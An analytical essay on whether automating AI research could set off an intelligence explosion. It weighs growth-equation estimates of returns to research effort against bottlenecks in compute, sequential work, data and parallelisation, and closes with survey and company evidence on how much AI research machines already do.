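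If machines made the research workforce ten times larger, and it then grew at its old rate, progress would speed up sharply, then slow again as the easier ideas ran out. In the model, chips would eventually be 100,000 times denser than they would have been otherwise, but the economy's technology would be only about twice as good. These figures extrapolate far beyond what Bloom and colleagues observed, and they assume that ten times as many researchers do ten times as much useful work. They also ignore physical limits, which would stop chips from getting denser long before they reached a gain of that size.

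A single increase in the workforce, however large, therefore produces only a burst of progress. Technology can keep growing faster than before only if the workforce also keeps growing faster than before. Human populations and research budgets can't double every year for long. A workforce of programs might be able to, if its improvements to AI added enough researchers.

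## When does a research feedback loop keep accelerating?

When AI programs improve AI software, the same computers can run more or better AI researchers, but fewer easy ideas are left. The feedback loop keeps accelerating if the added research capacity more than makes up for the harder ideas. Economists weigh these effects with a standard equation that goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones on how research drives economic growth.

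### Two exponents

Chan and colleagues write the equation like this:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software. If this year's methods need a third of the computing that last year's needed for the same performance, *A* has tripled. *E* is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which *A* rises. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

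growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The top of the fraction is what the researchers contribute. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much their work overlaps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.7, progress is only about 1.6 times as fast, because the researchers duplicate work and get in one another's way.

The bottom of the fraction is β (beta), which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimated the same parameter for chips and for the whole economy. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality makes the next percentage gain twice as hard. A workforce of fixed size would then progress at half its original rate after one doubling and a quarter after two.

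For the case where AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, Chan and colleagues make *E* proportional to *A*. This is straightforward if *A* measures how efficiently a model runs, because doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If *A* measures how efficiently a company can train a model, doubling it produces smarter researchers, not more of them. *E* is then proportional to *A* only if the gain in ability helps research as much as doubling the number of researchers would, an assumption that Chan and colleagues concede is questionable.

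With *A* in place of *E*, the growth rate is proportional to

A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, or *r*, so growth accelerates only if *r* is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, growth slows down.

Ord uses *r* for a different number, the exponent of *A* in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β. Both numbers pass 1 when λ passes β, so the threshold is the same, but their values can be far apart. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, the ratio λ/β is 5 and Ord's exponent is 1.8.

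This is why I. J. Good was not justified in saying that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that machines could take over AI research completely without setting off an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

### Seventeen months or nine years

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. When software quality doubles, the workforce doubles too, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^1.40, or about 2.64. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^1.01, or about 2.01. Progress therefore becomes about 1.31 times as fast, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

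They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace. Nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The table compares this case with two others that start at the same pace. In the last column, λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before.

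| Doubling of software quality | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (*r* ≈ 1.4) | λ = β (*r* = 1) | λ = 0.7, β = 1 (*r* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 10 months |
| Ninth | 16 days | 4.5 months | 2 years |
| All nine together | 17 months | 3.4 years | 8.9 years |

The two loops' second doublings differ by only about two months, which would be hard to detect in real data. But by the ninth doubling, one loop is advancing very quickly and the other has almost stopped.

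In the first column, software quality also becomes infinite, because infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 / (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. The equation therefore goes from a tenfold speed-up to infinite quality in under two months. This requires the tenth doubling to take 12 days, the twentieth 19 hours and the thirtieth little more than an hour.

The acceleration can't continue indefinitely, and it could slow early. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, while the third doubling in their example takes only 2.6 months. Progress can stay on the example's schedule beyond that point only if training gets faster or many of the improvements don't require training a new model from scratch.

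The 17-month estimate also depends on some generous inputs. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, as if they never got in one another's way. *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If we keep the same ratio but set λ at 0.7 and β at about 0.5, the tenfold speed-up takes 32 months.

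The starting pace matters too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples every year, or doubles every 7.6 months. At that pace, the original example takes 29 months. With both changes, it takes about four and a half years, which is still fast but would give governments much more time to notice and respond.

### What is *r* for AI research?

The example's estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for the research group Epoch AI. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort, and earlier estimates of how quickly software had become more efficient as a proxy for its results. *r* is 1 if doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

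The central estimates for the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. All are above the threshold, but the uncertainty is very large. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), one interval runs from 0.73 to 2.09 and the other from 0.38 to 2.71, so the evidence in those two fields is compatible with acceleration either continuing or dying out.

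The data are also poor. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a way of linking a neural network's layers that language researchers borrowed from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant. They call a λ above 1 unrealistic, and hope the ratio is more reliable than either exponent.

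Their second method compares the growth of OpenAI's resources with the growth of software efficiency. From 2022 to 2025 the company's computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight because it took roughly two-thirds of research spending. On a logarithmic scale, inputs then grew at about 1.15 a year and software efficiency at 1.1, so *r* is about 0.96. Using different data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research inputs both tripled every year, which puts *r* at about 1.

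There are several reasons the true value could be lower than these estimates:

- All of them come from years when companies were also using far more computing. Some advances, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), give large gains only in large models. If bigger computers made such gains possible, the estimates credit software with too much.
- The estimates assume that research needs only researchers. If it also needs computing for experiments, and the supply is fixed, a simple adjustment by Ho and Whitfill cuts *r* by two-thirds and brings every estimate below 1.
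- They measure efficiency, but people may care more about intelligence, which has plausibly grown more slowly.

And there are reasons it could be higher:

- Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and better software for letting it use tools.
- OpenAI builds on the work of outside researchers. Their numbers and computing have probably grown more slowly than its own, so including them would mean slower growth in effort for the same results.
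- A smarter researcher may be worth more than the equations assume.

The first reason for a lower value seems especially serious, because the model assumes a fixed stock of chips, and nobody has observed AI research under that condition. The estimates of *r* show that an explosion is a real possibility, but not that it is likely.

### How strong is the loop today?

The estimates so far concern a future in which machines do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop from software to models and back to research can already sustain itself. They measure a model's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double the amount of effective research, which means each point must increase it by about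 15%.

The best available estimate of the actual gain is about 9% per point. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and by the end of that period the company's engineers were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. To reach the threshold, it would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising. A better model helps more when it can take over a whole task than when it can only suggest a line of code.

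However, their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining depends heavily on *r*, and the same productivity data can support the opposite conclusion. If *r* is 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill found for language models, the threshold would be about 8% per point, and a gain of 9% would already exceed it.

### Twenty million researchers

The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues put it at about 20 million researchers for OpenAI's computers alone, and using that number in the equation gives absurd results. If 20 million machine researchers replaced 2,000 equally skilled people, the workforce would be 10,000 times as large. With λ at 0.7, progress would become about 630 times as fast, and software quality would double in about five hours. With λ at 1.40, as in the example, it would double in half a minute.

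Ho and Whitfill explain that Jones's equation has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that enough researchers could achieve anything in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to run experiments and wait for the results, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Jones wrote the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion is far outside that range.

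The 17-month example avoids the problem by starting at today's pace. In effect, it assumes that the huge new workforce initially achieves no more than the few thousand people it replaces. This cautious assumption offsets some of the optimism in the choice of λ, but it also leaves out what could be the largest single change, the jump in pace when machines first take over.

### Below the threshold

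When *r* is below 1, progress fizzles only if the stock of chips stays fixed. If companies keep adding chips, the workforce grows both because there are more computers and because each one runs more researchers. In the model, software quality then settles into exponential growth at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of computing.

When *r* is 0.7, that multiple is about 2.3. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If the computing used for machine researchers grew at that rate, software quality would double every three months, faster than the 4.5 months in the example, even though *r* is well below the threshold. Without the feedback from software to the workforce, the same growth in computing would double software quality only every ten months.

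*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point without relying on *r*.

In the conservative scenario in that 2025 paper, there is no software feedback loop, training runs stop growing, and existing trends in efficiency and computing slow by about 30%. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-millionfold in a decade. This would not be an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, but the research workforce would be growing far faster than any in history.

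### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation, and that growth can be faster than any exponential and still remain finite. Suppose a measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow by 1,000% in the hundredth month but would still be finite.

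The equation dA/dt = A log A has this property. Ord suggests that it could hold if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the total rose, because they could use one another's results. The growth rate would then rise exponentially, producing the double exponential that Kurzweil favoured. This balance would fail if researchers duplicated even a little work or new ideas became even slightly harder to find, so Ord would treat the case as minor if feedback were instantaneous.

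Researchers have to build and test a new AI system before it can help with the next one, but the standard equation assumes that each tiny improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. Ord compares the delay to that between a loudspeaker and a microphone 30 metres away. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume climbs in steps of that length, whereas a step in AI research can last months.

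This delay is the generation time. If it can't fall below, say, one day, only a finite number of turns of the loop can happen before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains become. To reach infinity in a finite time, the loop has to complete infinitely many turns, so the turns have to get shorter and shorter. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next one arrive sooner.

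Ord turns this into a theorem. Software quality reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. One of his two examples meets this condition and the other does not.

In the first, the turns take 1 month, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and each turn multiplies *A* by 2^A. If *A* starts at 1, it goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits, all in just over two months. But there is no singularity, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … eventually exceeds any number, so infinitely many turns would take forever.

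In the second, the *n*th turn takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is only slightly shorter, and adds 1/n to *A*. The times add up to about 101 months, while the gains add up to infinity, so there is a singularity. Yet a month before the singularity, *A* has risen by only about 460.

The first loop would be far more alarming to live through, although only the second reaches infinity. Whether a model contains a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the process would be.

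The practical question is how short the generation time can get. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that training runs and experiments could keep getting faster because better algorithms have made them more efficient in the past. Ord accepts that they could get much faster but expects each kind of loop to reach a minimum generation time.

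Suppose that each turn in the 17-month example doubles software quality and that no turn can take less than a month. The first six doublings go as before and take about 15 months. After that, software quality doubles every month, which multiplies it by about 4,000 a year, compared with about six at the start. Growth has stopped accelerating but is still extremely fast. Ord finds a similar sequence plausible, in which progress speeds up from a human pace to a machine pace, continues exponentially for a while and then levels off.

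Some measures of performance could also become infinite harmlessly. A program's average time between mistakes would be infinite if it simply stopped making mistakes at one kind of task. Ord warns that the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, behaves similarly. It could become infinite for a system that was perfectly reliable at routine computer work but still lacked creativity or learned slowly.

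### Does a smarter machine design a proportionately smarter one?

In Chalmers's argument, each machine designs a better one. The argument relies on his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine that is 10% more capable than its designer can design one that is at least 10% more capable than itself.

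If each generation improves on the last by a fixed percentage, growth is exponential in the number of generations. At 10% per generation, a thousandfold improvement takes 73 generations, or 73 years at one a year and six years at one a month. For progress to accelerate over time, the generations must also get shorter or the percentage gains larger.

The premise can also fail because gains that keep shrinking can add up to a limited total, as the computer scientist Toby Walsh warns in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Even a slow decline can have this effect. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before, the machines never become more than about 2.7 times as capable as the first one.

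The standard equation cannot produce a ceiling like this. When *r* is below 1, progress keeps slowing but never stops. Ord notes that this results from the equation's simple form, and that slightly more flexible equations easily produce ceilings. So someone who expects machine intelligence to level off soon has a reason to distrust the equation, whatever the estimates of *r* are.

Chalmers supports his premise with the example of Alan Turing. He argues that Turing was better at design than an average person by a relatively small amount, yet Turing could design a computer while an average person would design nothing of importance. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), a philosopher's critique of the growth claims, finds two faults with this argument.

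The Turing example is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. Chalmers also moves from intelligence to the ability to design machines without justifying the step. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes a related objection from Walsh, that being good at a task differs from being able to make oneself better at it.

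Chalmers anticipated part of this and wrote that the argument could use some other capacity instead of intelligence. Thorstad replies that Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, so the example fails in that form too. He is right about Turing, but better evidence now exists. AI systems write code and run experiments, so researchers can measure how much a more capable model adds to AI research. The figure of 9% per point is a rough estimate of this.

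### Thorstad's case against the growth

Thorstad also gives five general reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow explosively. The first is that claims of sustained exponential or faster growth are extraordinary, so they need extraordinary evidence.

The claim is more extraordinary the further the growth has to go. Thorstad disputes that machines will surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. The tenfold speed-up in the 17-month example takes about nine doublings, which make software roughly 500 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. So an improvement of that size has already happened once, over seven years. A repeat in 17 months would be extraordinary, but much less so than the leap Thorstad disputes.

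Thorstad's second reason is that ideas get harder to find, for machines as well as for people. This is correct, but the standard equation already includes it as β. The disagreement is over whether the workforce would grow quickly enough to compensate. Thorstad offers examples from other fields but no estimate for AI.

His third and fourth reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. A process with many steps can go no faster than its slowest step allows, and chips cannot shrink forever. Physical limits mean that an explosion must end, and Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1, but we can't infer from these limits whether it would end after two doublings or fifty.

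The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. He points out that if intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972.

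The chess and Go results weaken the case for acceleration less than they seem to, because both use Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. A larger problem for this objection is that the feedback loop doesn't require exponential growth in intelligence. It can also continue if cheaper software allows more copies of equally capable researchers, which Ord calls a labour explosion. But this reply gives up Good's original claim, because a billion competent researchers could transform AI research without any of them being an ultraintelligent machine.

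Thorstad's strongest point is that evidence from one moment cannot support claims about long-run growth, and Ord's mathematics supports it. Unless we know the form of the equation, returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because later returns could be much higher or lower. This problem also applies to the sceptics' case, since a loop that is too weak today could strengthen as machines take over more of the work. But a tenfold speed-up takes only about nine doublings in the 17-month example, so forecasting one requires much less extrapolation than forecasting minds as far above ours as ours are above a mouse's.

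## What could slow machine researchers down?

The standard equation for a research feedback loop leaves out much of what AI research needs besides researchers, including computers for experiments, data to learn from, and time for one result to lead to the next.

A limit on any of these can slow the acceleration or end it. If every experiment took twice as long, each advance would come later, but progress could still speed up. A limit that gets tighter as the workforce grows is more serious, because extra researchers eventually add nothing.

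### Computing power for experiments

Researchers with an idea for improving AI usually test it by training a model, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models.

A company with a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips might use the extra labour to choose its experiments more carefully or design smaller ones. But if every promising idea still needed a large test, most of the new researchers would be waiting for chips. The elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus used for the whole economy, measures how easily labour can replace computing in research. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed supply of computing, but if it is below 1, that supply puts a ceiling on research effort however many researchers are added.

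Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee. Each 1% fall in the relative price of computing went with a rise of about 2.58% in computing per employee. This elasticity of 2.58 suggests that labour substitutes for computing very well.

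Their other estimate counts experiments instead of raw computing, and assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a company's biggest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

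The table shows what these estimates would mean if the supply of computing or experiments stayed fixed and labour and computing mattered equally at the start. It also includes a lower figure, 0.89, which Whitfill and Wu got from the raw-computing model by calculating the price of computing differently.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | With 10,000 times | With unlimited researchers |
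|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | 3,200 times | unlimited |
| 0.89 | 7 times | 30 times | 325 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

In Whitfill and Wu's model, any elasticity below 1 rules out a runaway from software alone, unless each discovery makes the next one easier. They find that exception implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion. But in the middle row, an elasticity slightly below 1 still allows a very large speed-up. If computing initially counted for two-thirds of research instead of half, the ceiling in that row would fall from 325 times to about 30.

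The 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, are too few to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu also didn't know how much computing went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. A different but constant ratio would leave their estimates unchanged. But if the ratio changed over time, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. The optimistic estimate is also doubtful, because accounting for the size of training runs changed the result completely, which should not have happened if raw computing were the right measure.

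A shortage of chips would slow machine researchers less if they could reliably predict a large model's behaviour from a small one. If a test at a thousandth of the size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many with the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. Machine researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating for small experiments to keep relieving the shortage.

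A shortage of chips could also make good ideas less valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study which found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result 2.5-fold a year in the largest models, but only 1.5-fold in small ones. They illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is the computing used for training and *C* is the model's ability:

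C = min(A, T) · T

If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles the model's ability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* further, even to a million, has no effect until the company gets more chips.

Machine researchers could also ease a shortage of computing by designing better chips and earning money to buy more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds of 50% that the software feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements rather than measurements, and the chip loops are slower. But if the odds are anywhere near right, a shortage of computing could stop an explosion driven by software alone but only delay one that also involves chips.

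### The tenth of the work that stays slow

Suppose machines do 90% of a research project a hundred times faster and the other 10% takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.10 + 0.90/100) ≈ 9.2

If machines did 90% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 10 times faster. This limit follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies to science. Giving the machines more of the work helps much more than making them faster. If they did 99% of it, the limit would rise to 100 times.

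Charles Jones, whose 1995 paper is the source of the standard growth equation, and several co-authors have applied this idea to whole economies. They argue that production is like a chain whose weak links are essential tasks that are hard to improve. As machines make the other tasks cheaper, those tasks make up a shrinking share of the total cost, so improving them further makes little difference. This would help explain why computers could become millions of times cheaper without causing explosive economic growth.

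Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies similar reasoning to research. In his model, the speed-up depends on the share of tasks machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A high score on a coding test is evidence only of how productive machines are at some of the tasks.

Weak links also make it harder for extra copies of a model to compensate for a lack of skill. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, meaning that extra work on one can't fully make up for a shortage on another. If no copy can tell a promising experiment from a hopeless one, a million copies will write more code, but much of it will be for hopeless experiments. Making the model cheaper to run allows more copies, but only a more capable model would choose experiments better.

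However, a weak link is a lasting obstacle only if machines never learn to do the task. Suppose people still do 10% of the work this year, 5% next year and 2.5% the year after. The limit on the speed-up then rises from 10 times to 20 times to 40 times. If automation stopped at 95%, the limit would stay at 20 times.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find roughly this condition for faster-than-exponential growth. In their model, research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and bottlenecks don't prevent it as long as machines take over tasks quickly enough. In one simple simulation where machines do all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, the model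 reaches a singularity within six years.

Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks will matter. So Davidson and colleagues have shown that weak links needn't prevent an explosion, but not that automation will advance fast enough to overcome them. Even a permanent tenfold limit on the speedup would allow a decade of progress in a year.

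### Work that has to happen in order

If four training runs take three months each, and each depends on the results of the one before, they take a year whether a thousand researchers are waiting for the results or ten million.

Companies can spend less time waiting for training runs by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either can go. A company that doubles its training efficiency can halve the length of a run or keep the length and get a better model, but it can't get the full benefit of both. If it keeps choosing better models, its runs won't get shorter.

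The economist Phil Trammell has added a limit on how much research can be done in parallel to the standard growth model. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he imagines a robot factory that hires every available engineer. Its productivity won't double in ten minutes, because the engineers have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools could shorten the process. With an accurate simulator, for example, engineers could test many changes at once.

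Trammell therefore proposes that two things limit useful research effort: the number of researchers, and the ability to divide up their work, coordinate it and put the results together. Whichever is scarcer sets the pace. He calls this ability parallelisation technology, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents is an example. What happens after machines take over research depends on how quickly it improves:

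- If it keeps up with the growing workforce, progress accelerates just as the standard equation predicts.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

Historical estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, can't be used to tell these outcomes apart. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than any difficulty in coordinating them. If so, past data are little guide to what happens when researchers become abundant.

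A new copy of an AI researcher starts with everything the original knew, and copies can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects these advantages to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But today's copies share the same biases, so they may all overlook the same thing. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

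Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. His argument casts more doubt on forecasts of when it would happen, because they depend on a quantity that researchers have barely studied. He proposes measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time, and finding the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

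### Data and quick answers

Language models first learned mainly from text that people had already written. Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Models have since come to rely more on data they generate themselves, the supply of which depends on computers rather than human writers. In mathematics and coding, a model can make many attempts at a problem, a program can check which ones succeeded, and training can reinforce whatever worked.

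The method works best where checking is fast and reliable. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof almost at once, but a biologist may wait weeks for the result of an experiment, and the result may still be unclear. This is why Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid progress to come to software, games and mathematics before it comes to messier fields. A shortage of data could therefore hold machines back in medicine while they continued to improve at AI research.

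Only some AI research is easy to check. Agents can quickly find out whether a change makes a model run faster. Testing a new basic design for a model takes much more computing power, because they have to train the model first. Cunningham and colleagues expect machines to help most with the improvements that are easy to check, and some of these can only yield limited gains. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50% of its full efficiency can become at most twice as efficient on that chip.

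Progress could speed up and then stall early if machine researchers can improve only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and machines know how to improve only one of them. Even if they cut its cost to nothing, training becomes only twice as efficient. There are no further gains until they learn to improve the other process.

Researchers also disagree about how much software progress depends on data. Cunningham and colleagues quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress." If he is right, companies might run out of easy gains once they have thoroughly filtered the text they already own. They could still improve their models with better practice problems, which AI systems could help design. A study that Cunningham and colleagues also cite found that most algorithmic progress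 comes from helping models learn more from each piece of data, which would make a data shortage much less likely.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data came up in five.

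Fifteen researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected machines to have more trouble with the ideas. Two thought the real difficulty was validation. A machine can produce any number of research ideas, but it also has to recognise the few good ones, which even experts with decades of experience struggle to do. One PhD student argued that this would be especially hard because most ideas are mediocre and a handful are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical.

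Models' research judgement has improved since the interviews. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in a comparison by Anthropic, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. This is evidence against the idea that judgement will remain a job for humans, though choosing a good next step is easier than founding a new line of research.

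Of the 25 researchers interviewed, those at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

Company researchers explained the disagreement by saying they had seen first-hand how quickly earlier objections failed. Sceptics replied that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Both explanations may well be true, so neither group's confidence means much without evidence to support it.

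The people interviewed don't represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews are more useful as a guide to which limits researchers take seriously than as a forecast of which will matter.

### Slower or stopped?

Whether these limits slow progress or stop it depends on the conditions, which the table lists for a feedback loop that runs through software.

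| Limit | Slows the acceleration if | Ends it if |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for experiments | Careful design and small tests can replace large ones | Progress needs large tests and the supply of chips is fixed |
| Tasks that resist automation | Machines keep taking over what is left | Some essential share of the work stays with people |
| Steps in sequence | Better tools keep shortening the steps or letting more work happen at once | The steps reach a minimum length, or coordination improves too slowly |
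| Data and checking | Models can generate and check their own practice material | The skills that AI research needs depend on slow or scarce feedback |

In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill list many of the same bottlenecks (METR 2026). They judge that the evidence for any one of them is not overwhelming, so a long and rapid acceleration remains possible. But the evidence that companies can overcome the bottlenecks isn't overwhelming either, and any one of them could be enough to stop an acceleration.

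### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in outside inputs, such as people and chips. Bottlenecks make this harder to achieve because they reduce how much a better model adds to research. By their rough estimate, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised research productivity by about 9%, below the 15% needed for acceleration to sustain itself.

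The same estimate can be turned into a single number for the strength of the loop, by multiplying the links between better software, better models and more research:

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

The 1 is their value for *r*. The 0.087 is the 9% gain per point on a logarithmic scale, and 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. The loop sustains itself if the result is above 1. At 0.56, a 1% improvement in software eventually leads to another 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. So the feedback would already more than double the effect of outside effort, but it would fade if that effort stopped growing.

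The true figure is probably lower, because the fourfold productivity gain behind it is very likely an overestimate. Cunningham and colleagues also note that labour is only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third and computing for the rest, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold. The strength of the loop is then about 0.19, and feedback adds less than a quarter to the effect of outside effort.

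But these figures are averages over a period that began in February 2025, and newer models seem to help more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In September, Chan and colleagues judged that the gains from newer systems had not reached the threshold but were probably approaching it.

Progress below the threshold can still be very fast while companies keep adding chips and people. If a bottleneck weakened the feedback loop from 1.1 to 0.9, the acceleration would no longer sustain itself, but the loop would still eventually multiply the effect of outside effort by ten.

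## How much AI research do machines do now, and has discovery sped up?

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much machines already contribute to AI research. Most of the figures come from AI companies, which choose what to measure and what to publish. But in autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before.

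### A quarter of the tasks

AI does 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only broad supervision, according to an index the company published in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for outsiders to see how far AI is building its own successors.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 specific types of task at the lowest level. Claude, its AI system, investigated how people and AI did this work. A separate Claude model then graded AI's part on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working entirely alone.

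The 26% is the work Claude did at the second-highest level. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the measured work and did none of it entirely alone.
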